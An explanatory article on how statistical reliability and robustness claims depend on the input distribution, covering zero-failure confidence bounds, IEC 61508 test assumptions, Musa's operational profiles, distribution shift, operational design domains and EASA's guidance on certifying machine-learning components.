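# Operational profiles and test-distribution assumptions behind statistical robustness claims

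## What does a statistical robustness claim say, and where does the input distribution enter?

A statistical robustness claim gives an upper limit on how often a system fails, and a level of confidence in that limit. For example, a developer might claim with 99% confidence that a network misreads fewer than one road sign in a thousand. Safety engineers have made such claims for decades about conventional software, including the programs that shut down nuclear reactors, and developers now make them about neural networks, automated vehicles and language models. Nobody can test every input, so testers try a random sample and infer the rest, as pollsters do with voters. Just as a poll of one city does not give the vote of the whole country, a test sample supports a claim only about the mix of inputs from which it was drawn.

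### Demands, failures and the oracle

A demand is one complete input or task on which the system can succeed or fail. For an image classifier it is one picture, but for control software it can be much larger. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, describes a program that reads two variables in each of 100 successive cycles, so a single demand is a point in a 200-dimensional space.

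A failure is an output that departs from the requirements. Testers use a procedure called an oracle to decide whether an output is a failure. For a reactor protection system the oracle is simple, because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. For a classifier it is usually a set of human labels, which contain mistakes.

The probability in a statistical robustness claim comes from the distribution of inputs. A conventional program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some software experts once dismissed talk of software reliability as meaningless for this reason. The reply, now widely accepted, is that it is uncertain which inputs will arrive and whether the program will fail on any of them.

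Let f(d) be 1 if the system fails on demand d and 0 if it succeeds, and let p(d) be the frequency of d in actual use. The whole set of frequencies p is the operational profile, which engineers build from usage records, simulation or expert estimates. The failure probability is then

Q = Σ p(d) × f(d), summed over all possible demands.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define it the same way, as the chance of an incorrect output on an input drawn at random from the distribution. Safety engineers call it the probability of failure on demand. For a system with internal randomness, such as a language model that samples its words, f(d) becomes a number between 0 and 1 and the sum keeps its form. The function f depends on the system and its requirements, while p depends on the people and surroundings that supply the demands. A change of users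 can therefore change Q even if the code stays the same.

When demands fall into separate classes, the sum simplifies to Q = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ, where pᵢ is the frequency of class i and qᵢ is the failure probability within it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who collects 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who collects 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the classifier's accuracy is 90.7%, so Q is 9.3%. Both testers measured accuracy correctly for their own samples, but neither sample had Germany's mix of cats and dogs.

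### The zero-failure bound

Nobody knows Q, so the assessor has to infer it. Suppose the assessor draws N demands at random from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. Each demand succeeds with probability 1 − Q, so N independent demands all succeed with probability (1 − Q)^N. The assessor picks a tolerable risk of error, α, and solves

(1 − q)^N = α, which gives q = 1 − α^(1/N).

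This q is the confidence bound, and the confidence level is 1 − α. If the true failure probability were above q, the probability of N successes in a row would be less than α. So whatever the true failure probability is, the method produces a bound below it with probability at most α.

For a bound of one in a thousand at 99% confidence, N = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,602.9, so the formula requires 4,603 failure-free demands. Bishop and colleagues give the usual figure of 4,602, but 0.999 to the power 4,602 is 0.01001, slightly above the target of 0.01. The one-test difference arises from two meanings of "99% confidence". In the derivation above, it describes the method, which rarely gives bounds that are too low. Bishop and colleagues take it to mean that the probability that Q exceeds one in a thousand is only 0.01. That reading needs a prior, a distribution of belief about Q before any tests.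 If the prior treats all values of Q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the exponent becomes N + 1 and 4,602 tests are just enough.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so the bound simplifies to ln(1/α) / N. At 95% confidence ln(1/α) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after N successes and no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/N. At 99% the numerator is 4.6. The number of demands needed is inversely proportional to the bound, so Ladkin and Littlewood list 3,000 failure-free demands for a bound of one in a thousand at 95% confidence and 30,000 for one in ten thousand. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that engineers tested the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one in a thousand.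 With no failures, that many demands give a 99% bound of 0.00092.

### The assumptions in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. For systems that act only on occasional demands, it attaches five assumptions to the calculation, which Bishop and Povyakalo set out:

1. The test data follow the same distribution as the demands during operation. This excludes suites of hand-picked hard cases, benchmarks with equal numbers from every class (unless use is equally balanced), and logs from another site whose users send a different mix.
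2. Test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of failure. A tester may not count 500 almost identical video frames as 500 demands, or let one run inherit memory from the run before.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs. This excludes a leaky oracle. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the true bound is twice the calculated one.
4. There are more than 100 tests. The exact formula needs no such minimum, and at N = 100 the rule of three is already within 2% of it, so this assumption excludes little that anyone would want to claim.
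5. No failure occurs during the tests. A team may not find a failure, repair the fault and carry on counting. The repaired program is a new program, and its count starts at zero.

Reactor protection nearly meets these conditions. The system normally resets after each shutdown, which makes successive demands independent, and the correct response is easy to specify. The conditions are harder to meet elsewhere. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to use an operating system in a safety function and presents its 100 million failure-free hours as evidence. They argue that the only plausible unit of testing is a whole session from start-up to shut-down, including the order and timing of every input. By that measure, the log covers a tiny fraction of the possible sessions, and hardly any of the recorded sessions will ever recur.

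They are just as strict about the input distribution, which must be "identical" to that of future use. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. In this mode, the normal critical function routinely fails. The operating history does not contain that combination. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, although the two distributions differ only at that point. No assessor can show exact identity in practice, and a small mismatch in frequencies need not invalidate the claim. But the example shows that two distributions that look alike can give different failure rates.

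IEC 61508 is inconsistent about which input distribution test data should follow. In a mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022), software engineer Derek Jones noted that two of the clauses he quotes from its statistical annex call for test data in the proportions of real operation, while another calls only for uniform random sampling over the input space. Uniform sampling yields a valid bound, but for a user who sends every possible input equally often. Voting on the third edition of the relevant part closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists a revision of the annex with new wording, explanations and examples. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the full new edition.

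Proposals for certifying AI carry a similar condition. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a certificate, issued before deployment, that gives an upper bound on the failure probability over a declared operational domain. The certificate does not cover inputs from outside that domain, and a separate detector has to flag them while the system runs. Even inside the domain, the failure probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

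### Inputs across use, and changes around one input

Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" more narrowly, for whether a network's output stays the same when someone changes an input slightly. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case: does any change within a given distance flip the output? No distribution is involved. Probabilistic robustness concerns the proportion of changes that flip it, and a proportion does need one. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the local robustness of an input x as

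R(x) = the probability that the network gives x′ the same output as x,

where x′ is a randomly altered copy of x. The perturbation distribution governs the alterations. It may be uniform noise within a small radius, or it may vary with the input, as *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) allows. Camera noise that grows in dark scenes would be a case of the latter.

R(x) describes one picture and its near neighbours. A claim about the system in use requires averaging R(x) over the pictures it will receive, and this average depends on the operational profile. Suppose random noise changes the output for 0.01% of altered copies of a daytime picture and for 3% of altered copies of a night picture. With the same noise, the average rate of change is about 0.3% if a tenth of the pictures are taken at night and about 1.5% if half are.

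"99.9% robust" can thus mean that 99.9% of the alterations to one picture are harmless, or that 99.9% of pictures pass some local test. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, compare existing definitions and find that a common one combines the two. It counts a picture as robust if the share of harmful alterations stays below a tolerance, then limits the probability that a picture is not robust. The result is a probability about a probability, and they reasonably object that such definitions are hard to interpret. Zhao's definition can also mislead, because it compares the output for x′ with the output for x, not with the correct answer. A sign that the network misreads in the same way under every alteration gets a perfect R(x), even though an oracle would count every one of those outputs as a failure.

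### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the testing and deployment distributions. The joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct answers Y factors as either P(Y|X) P(X) or P(X|Y) P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the input frequencies P(X) change while the relation P(Y|X) stays fixed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but a stop sign keeps the same label. In the sum for Q, this changes the weights p(d) but not f(d).

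Label shift is a change in the class frequencies P(Y), while the inputs within each class, P(X|Y), keep their distribution. In the German pets example, the cats look the same in both testers' samples and only their share differs, so the classifier's failure probabilities of 5% for cats and 15% for dogs carry over to any other mix of the two. A class that nobody has tested has no measured failure probability to carry over, as in the example of label shift that Hodge and colleagues give, where a class is new in deployment.

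Concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged but changes P(Y|X), the relation between input and correct answer. For example, if doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for a diagnosis, the same patients arrive with the same readings, but the correct answer changes for some of them. Because f(d) itself has changed, correcting the frequencies cannot make the old test results valid, and the assessor has to judge the outputs again by the new definition.

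Real changes rarely fit just one of these types. In another example from Hodge and colleagues, a car that moves from American to British roads meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts all at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that the pure forms of shift do not suffice for common tasks. It also lists "population drift" as a name for covariate shift and "prior probability shift" as a name for label shift.

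### Why more tests do not help

Let Q_test be the failure probability under the test profile and Q the failure probability in deployment. The error of a test result splits into two parts:

estimate − Q = (estimate − Q_test) + (Q_test − Q).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. If the tester who collected mostly cats uses 100 pictures in those proportions, the 95% margin around an accuracy of 94% is nearly 5 percentage points, wide enough to include the German figure of 90.7%. With 1,000 pictures the margin is about 1.5 points, and the German figure lies outside it. With 100,000 the margin is 0.15 points, but the estimate is still 3.3 points too high.

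If the tests omit a kind of demand on which the system fails, more testing lowers the zero-failure bound without making it any more accurate. Suppose 2% of deployment demands are of a kind that never appears in the tests, and the system fails on all of them. The true failure probability is then at least 2%, but 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.1%, and three million give 0.0001%.

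Bishop and colleagues separate doubt that comes from limited evidence, which a formula can convert into a confidence level, from doubt about the assumptions. The second kind is harder to quantify and likely to need expert judgement. How much doubt about the input distribution matters is partly an empirical question. Littlewood and Strigini write that, in theory, a wrong profile can leave the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. They add that some authors expect the mistakes likely in practice to do little harm, but in 1997 they thought there was too little experience for a tester to know beforehand which approximations were safe.

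## What is an operational profile, and how is one built?

The weights p(d) in the sum for Q are hard to determine for a system that nobody has used yet. John Musa, a software manager at AT&T Bell Labs, did much to make determining them a routine part of engineering. Bell Labs teams were already testing with operational profiles by 1990, and Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to build them.

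Musa recommended the profile mainly as a way to divide up work. A team that knows which functions its customers use most can assign most of its programmers and testers to them. If the team then has to stop testing and ship to meet its schedule, those functions have already had the most testing.

### Musa's method

Musa builds the profile from operations. An operation is a major task, such as forwarding a fax, that the system completes before it turns to something else. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, describe five steps:

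1. List everyone and everything that can start an operation. For Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service that Musa adapted from a real AT&T project, these are the subscribers, the system administrators, the telephone network and the service itself.
2. List the operations that each of them starts, using requirements, manuals and interviews. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred entries.
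3. Ask an expert on each kind of user to look for gaps in the list.
4. Find out how often each operation occurs, from system logs, an earlier release, business records or the marketing department.
5. Divide each rate by the total of all the rates, which turns it into a probability.

Building an operational profile takes about half a staff hour per operation, so a list of 200 operations takes about 100 hours. In Musa's (1999) sample profile for Fone Follower, voice calls that someone answers at a number without a pager have a probability of 0.18. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa's StickyMinds article for testers, gives fax calls a 17% share, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases.

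Within an operation, however, Musa groups inputs by how the software processes them and gives each group an equal chance of supplying a test case. If the groups for a fax were local, long-distance and foreign numbers, only a third of the test faxes would go to local numbers, even if nine in ten real faxes did. Musa also lets testers run critical operations more often than customers do. Both choices make sense for finding faults, but they make the sample unsuitable for the zero-failure bound.

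### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Most testers want to find faults so that programmers can remove them. They look where they expect trouble, at extreme values, odd combinations and heavy loads. An assessor who wants to estimate Q needs demands in the proportions that occur in ordinary use, even if nearly all of them succeed.

A tester can find many faults without making a system much more reliable, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. The classic evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. As Zhao (2026) recounts in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. With 1,000 installations, such a fault would cause a failure at one of them about every five years, but any one customer would almost never encounter it. Zhao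 calculates that removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year at a single installation, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Littlewood and Strigini define the size of a fault as the probability that it makes the software fail on a demand drawn from the operational profile. The probability that N random tests from the profile reveal a fault of size s is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which is close to N × s when that product is small. Random testing therefore tends to find large faults first.

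Testing in proportion to use is not always the fastest way to remove faults. Musa and Williams imagine a system in which customers use operation A 90% of the time and operation B 10%. Each operation has ten faults, every fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it follows the profile and spends nine hours on A, the weighted total falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. But spending all ten hours on A would lower it further, to 1.0. The special advantage of testing in proportion to use is that the results also estimate Q.

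A team can use both hand-picked tests and tests drawn from the operational profile if it counts them separately. Littlewood and Strigini exclude hand-picked tests from N, the number of tests used to calculate the confidence bound. As a cautious alternative, they suggest counting the hand-picked tests that fail and ignoring those that pass.

### Test runs, input cases and subprofiles

Littlewood and Strigini wrote their guidelines at the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London. Their procedure is more demanding than Musa's because its main purpose is to support a numerical reliability claim.

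The tester starts by defining a test run, a stretch of execution that succeeds or fails as a whole. Runs should be independent of each other, and this often determines how long they must be. In a spacecraft's control software, a failure in one control cycle makes a failure in the next more likely, so it may make sense to treat a whole manoeuvre or mission phase as one run. In a telephone exchange, the natural run is a call, but every call changes the records that the next one uses. Testers can still use calls as runs if they sample them far apart in time, or if they can show from the design that the details of one call cannot affect the next.

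The input case is everything that can affect the outcome of the run. It includes the explicit inputs and may also include their order and timing, the program's stored values, and the load on the computer. A run and its input case together make up one demand.

The tester then divides use into subprofiles. A subprofile is the distribution of demands within one situation, such as launch or orbit for a spacecraft, or one group of users. If m stands for a mode of operation, the frequency of a demand d in the complete profile is

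P(d) = Σ P(d | m) × P(m), summed over all modes.

Results for each mode still apply at a site with a different mix of modes, provided that the demands within each mode keep the same distribution. Suppose an exchange fails on one call in 10,000 at normal load and one in 1,000 when overloaded. If 2% of a site's calls arrive during overload, Q is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.00012. If 20% do, Q is 0.00028.

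### Specifying the frequencies

If a tester could list every possible input case with its probability, it might be feasible to test them all and do without statistics. Usually there are far too many, and Littlewood and Strigini offer three practical methods, which testers can combine:

- **A formula.** The weights of parts on an assembly line may follow a normal distribution, and the time of day at which a program runs may be uniform.
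- **A list of demand classes with a probability for each.** This leaves open how often each demand occurs within its class, so the tester needs another method for that.
- **A process that produces the demands.** It may be a simulator, a group of human operators or a recording of earlier use.

A tester who uses a formula or a list has to specify how the variables occur together. In the guidelines' example, a program takes descriptions of hospital patients as input, and 45% of the patients are male, 55% are female and 10% are pregnant. A generator that draws sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of the test patients pregnant men.

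| Patients | Actual share | Share if drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant men | 0% | 4.5% |
| Pregnant women | 10% | 5.5% |
| Other men | 45% | 40.5% |
| Other women | 45% | 49.5% |

Testers will probably notice the pregnant men in the test data, but they could more easily miss that the share of pregnant women has fallen from 10% to 5.5%. If the program mishandles 2% of these women's records, the failures make up 0.2% of real demands but only 0.11% of tests. The separate percentages were all correct, but the tester needed the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values. The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 20 separate percentages and more than a million combinations.

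Simulators and recordings avoid much of this work. A missile simulator can use the known laws of flight and sample the wind from measured distributions, so speed, height and attitude vary together as they would in a real flight. A recording from a working plant preserves the combinations of readings because the plant produced them all at once.

Recordings and simulators both have limits. If the conditions for an emergency shutdown have arisen ten times in a plant's history, the recordings supply only ten tests. Recordings also lose their value when the new software controls the plant differently from the old, because the plant will then produce different readings. A simulator can omit something that affects the software. Worse, its designers may misunderstand the plant in the same way as the software's designers, in which case no test on the simulator will reveal the mistake.

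For interactive systems, testers often describe use as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, build such a usage model by first listing the states of use and the possible moves, then attaching the probabilities. Random walks through the model produce test cases, and its long-run behaviour gives the operational profile. Suppose the user of a text editor goes from typing to searching with probability 0.1 at each step, and from searching back to typing with probability 0.5. In the long run, moves in the two directions must be equally frequent, so searching takes up 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth, of all steps. Where nothing is known about the probabilities, Poore and Trammell advise giving every move out of a state the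 same one. In the editor this would raise the share of searching to one half, so equal probabilities are still a strong assumption. The next move in a Markov chain also depends only on the present state, so if the history matters, the modeller has to split the state. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a car's fully depressed brake pedal, which may need one state for waiting at a traffic light and another for an emergency stop.

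### Three sources of profile error

The test cases that come out of this process will differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini name three causes:

1. **Error of knowledge.** The tester is wrong about how people will use the system.
2. **Error of description.** The tester knows the real frequencies but simplifies them to generate tests, as in the hospital example.
3. **Sampling error.** The profile is right, but a finite set of random tests does not match it exactly.

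The first two produce the gap between Q_test and Q, and more tests reduce only the third.

Sampling error can still matter in a small campaign. Littlewood and Strigini describe control software that behaves quite differently within a narrow range of critical temperatures, where 1% of demands fall. With 100 random tests, there is a 37% chance that none falls in that range. The tester can prevent this by fixing the number of critical tests at 1% of the total and drawing temperatures at random within the range. This also guards against a flawed random-number generator giving the range the wrong share of tests. But the tester has to know beforehand that the range is special.

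### One profile or one for each site

A product may have thousands of users with different habits. One option is an average profile, which gives each demand its average probability across all their sites. Because Q is a weighted sum, the failure probability under this profile is the average of the failure probabilities at the individual sites. The average profile suits a manufacturer who wants to predict the total cost of failures in all the systems it has sold.

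An average failure probability across plants does not suit the regulator of a dangerous plant. Suppose nine of ten equally busy plants have a failure probability of 0.0001 and the tenth has 0.0091. The average is 0.001, but the tenth plant fails about nine times as often. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want a separate prediction for each plant that needs its own licence. For a new site they know nothing about, they accept the average as a best guess and suggest the worst known site's figure as a cautious one. Zhao makes a similar case for language models, where users of the same model can see very different failure rates.

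A supplier cannot run a separate test campaign for every customer of a mass-market product. In *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, Juhlin (1992) split each profile at AT&T into configuration and usage parts, so that testers could cover many customers with a manageable set of test environments. Such grouping works if the differences within a group do not affect failures. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a telephone exchange will probably behave the same whatever its local area code, but that a two-digit code might cause different behaviour from a three-digit one.

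### Costs and benefits

Building the profile was the largest cost of Musa's method. Littlewood and Strigini report that he estimated it at between one person-week and one person-year. An 18-month project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code needed about two person-months, or roughly 1% of the total effort. In his StickyMinds article, Musa puts the running cost of the whole method at 0.1% to 3% of a project's budget. These figures exclude the cost of a realistic simulator, where one is needed. At Sizewell B the test equipment and reactor simulator were expensive, but the regulator required dynamic testing anyway, and the statistical part added little to the cost.

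The best-known benefits come from International Definity, a private telephone exchange that AT&T sold to businesses. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release, and maintenance cost a tenth as much. System testing took half as long, and introducing a new product took 30% less time. AT&T had adopted the method as a company-wide "best current practice" in May 1991. Musa writes in *Software reliability-engineered testing* that AT&T approved only five of 30 proposed practices that year, and that a practice typically needed documented benefits from eight to ten projects to qualify.

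Definity's success cannot be credited to the method alone. *A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) describes several quality initiatives that AT&T completed on the product over five years, including incremental development. Comparing one release with the next cannot separate their effects. An experiment at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has a similar weakness. It compared three approaches to testing, and the two that used statistical testing for acceptance took about half the effort of the third, with similar or better defect densities. But it covered only two projects per approach, and the approaches also differed in other ways, such as how much testing the developers did themselves.

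None of these results shows that a profile gives accurate reliability estimates, and the early evidence on that question was mixed. Michael Lyu studied five space applications at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a telecommunications system with a million lines of code. His results supported the view that accurate predictions are possible in most circumstances, but he stressed the need to capture the operating environment as closely as possible. The Bell Labs paper *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a system whose reliability in beta testing, a trial with early users, differed from what the team expected from earlier tests. The paper attributes the difference to the operational profile.

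### New systems and rare events

Musa argued that the information needed to build a profile is usually available before the system exists, but on the business side of the company, where software engineers seldom look. Managers rarely approve a new product without a business case, which has to estimate how much customers will use each function. Failing that, engineers can make reasonable guesses. Musa held that even a profile with errors is far better than none.

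The accuracy of those guesses depends on the kind of system. Engineers who understand a chemical plant can judge fairly well how often its controller will meet each condition. People are less predictable, and Littlewood and Strigini note that forecasts of how they will use an information system are often wrong because users find unforeseen uses for new functions. A new feature can also change how often people use the old ones.

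Musa's reply is convincing when the profile is used to divide up work. If fax calls turn out to be 12% of use instead of 17%, they should still get a good share of the tests. When the profile is used for a confidence bound, the tolerable error depends on how small a failure probability the developer claims. If the profile omits a kind of demand that makes up one in 100,000 and always causes a failure, the omission adds only 1% to a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand, which hardly matters, but it is ten times a claimed probability of one in a million. Testers can allow for some profile error by running extra tests, but they need some idea of how large the error might be.

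Rare events are a problem even when the profile is right. If an event occurs in one demand in 100,000, then 4,603 random tests have less than a 5% chance of including it. Missing such events is serious because code that handles hardware failures or corrupted data runs rarely and is often faulty.

Littlewood and Strigini propose setting a separate, stricter requirement for such functions where their failure would be especially serious, and testing them more heavily. The tester then does not need to know how often the event occurs. Suppose the tester simulates a hardware fault in 300 independent runs and the software recovers every time. If the simulated faults are representative of real ones, the probability that the software fails to recover from such a fault is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Limiting how much these failures add to Q requires only an upper limit on how often the faults occur.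 If hardware faults affect at most one demand in 10,000, failures to recover from them add at most one in a million to Q.

Uncertainty about the profile is also a weak reason to skip statistical testing altogether. Littlewood and Strigini recall the synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The bug had a more than one in 100 chance of causing a failure on any mission, so 300 realistic simulated launches would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

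## How does an operational design domain differ from an input distribution?

An operational profile assigns a frequency to every kind of demand. Developers of automated vehicles and aircraft systems usually begin with an operational design domain (ODD), a simpler statement of the conditions in which the system should work. An ODD for a robotaxi might allow city streets with speed limits up to 60 km/h, at any hour and in any weather except snow. An assessor can tell from an ODD which demands may occur, but usually not how often.

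### How engineers write down an ODD

The term "operational design domain" comes from the car industry. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines it in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the full definition, which includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as required traffic or road features. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies a vocabulary for these conditions and sorts them into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and light) and moving elements (such as other traffic).

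In practice an ODD is mostly a list of parameters and ranges. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters with their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters limit one another. For instance, a car's tightest turn depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Engineers may record this in a table or in a machine-readable format such as OpenODD, from the automotive standards body ASAM.

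In the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for the component that contains the machine learning. The component's ODD can include parameters that matter only to its sensors, such as a camera's contrast or the blur from vibration. Its ranges may be narrower than the system's, for example with stricter weather limits, or in exceptional cases wider, to improve the model's performance. EASA does not prescribe a format, and *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that developers lack guidance on format and method.

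Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give a take-off example in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. The component's ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few take-off records from below sea level to train the network, so the network's own ODD starts at 0 feet. One corner of the ODD, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, is impossible because no runway is that high. Kaakai and colleagues allow an ODD to include frequencies, but only "when relevant".

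### One ODD, two failure probabilities

Consider an invented pedestrian detector for cars whose ODD allows driving at any hour. It misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. In a fleet where 10% of the pedestrians appear at night, the detector misses

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

In a taxi fleet that does much of its business after dark, the night share might be 40%. The detector then misses

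0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%.

The second fleet misses pedestrians three times as often, with the same detector and the same ODD. A developer's claim that the miss rate is below 0.5% is true only while the night share stays below 21%, and the ODD doesn't limit the night share. Even an assessor who knows both miss rates can conclude from the ODD only that the overall rate is between 0.1% and 2%.

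An ODD does fix the frequencies of excluded conditions at zero. If the developer removes night driving from the ODD and the cars refuse to drive in the dark, the miss rate is 0.1% for both fleets. In the sum for Q, the ODD determines which weights p(d) may be positive, but not how large they are.

### Coverage and representativeness

Tests have coverage if they reach every part of the ODD, and they are representative if each kind of demand is as frequent in the tests as in deployment. A test set of 1,000 daytime and 1,000 night-time pedestrians covers both parts of the detector's ODD, but the detector's expected miss rate on it is 1.05%, which is wrong for both fleets. A sample of 2,000 pedestrians from the first fleet would include about 200 at night, and the expected miss rate would be 0.29%, which is correct for that fleet.

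The balanced set is still useful because it contains five times as many night-time pedestrians, which gives a much better estimate of the miss rate at night. A small random sample can also lack coverage, as in the earlier critical temperatures example.

### What EASA asks applicants to show

EASA published its first proposal to turn its guidance into rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

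In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation directors that September.

The 2024 issue consists of numbered objectives, most with "anticipated means of compliance", which are EASA's suggestions for suitable evidence. Objective DA-03 requires the applicant to define the ODD's parameters. Under DA-07, experts review the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies, but neither objective requires frequencies.

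Frequencies become relevant when the applicant checks the data. Under DM-07, the applicant verifies that the data sets are complete (EASA's word for coverage) and representative. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each box. EASA also suggests projecting the data onto two or three dimensions and checking that the points fill the plot evenly. Where they cluster, the applicant should thin them out or add data elsewhere.

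For representativeness, the applicant verifies that the data are "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". EASA does not specify which distribution is right. If it is the distribution in operation, representative data will cluster, because aircraft spend most of their time in a few ordinary conditions. Following the advice on clusters would then thin them and make the data less representative. An applicant could keep two test sets, one for each purpose. EASA also lists statistical tests for comparing distributions and concedes that reliable information about frequencies within the ODD is hard to obtain.

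Two later objectives are final checks on this work. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. The suggested evidence has four parts:

- The applicant identified the input space correctly.
- The applicant has reassessed the ODD.
- All data sets comply with the data management requirements.
- There is "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", and this coverage has "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

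Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. Three of the five suggested checks concern tests against written requirements: whether the procedures were correct, whether the results were correct and any discrepancies justified, and whether the tests covered every requirement. The other two concern the ODD. The applicant evaluates performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" and shows "coverage of the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" when checking that the output is stable under small disturbances such as sensor noise. LM-16 does not list representativeness, so the evidence on it has to come from DM-07 and DM-08.

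Another objective, LM-04, depends on a distribution because it requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error in development and the expected error in operation. EASA notes that bounds derived from a model's complexity are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests deriving them from a large test set for now. Like the zero-failure bound, bounds derived from a test set hold for the distribution the test data came from.

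### Measuring coverage

EASA does not specify how many boxes an applicant needs or how full they must be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method with five steps:

1. Merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, from physics or from data.
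3. Remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where it matters more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test, and write new tests for the empty ones until none is left.

They demonstrate it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid a collision by climbing or descending. Its ODD has five variables: the relative altitude of the other aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time to closest approach (60 bins) and the system's previous advice (9 values). Together, these give 55,296,000 combinations.

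Covering every pair of bins from different variables is a much weaker requirement, and VerticalCAS has only 19,280 such pairs. But tests that cover every pair can still miss failures that need three conditions at once. Tests of a pedestrian detector could include rain at night, bicycles at night and bicycles in rain without ever including a bicycle on a rainy night.

Stefani and colleagues aim to cover all combinations, so they have to reduce the number. They first give the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice a single bin each, which leaves 192,000 combinations. They then remove encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart to come within 100 feet of each other vertically in the time left, or are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416. For example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 533 feet in ten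 seconds, so with ten seconds to go it cannot come within 100 feet vertically of a level-flying aircraft that is more than 633 feet above or below it.

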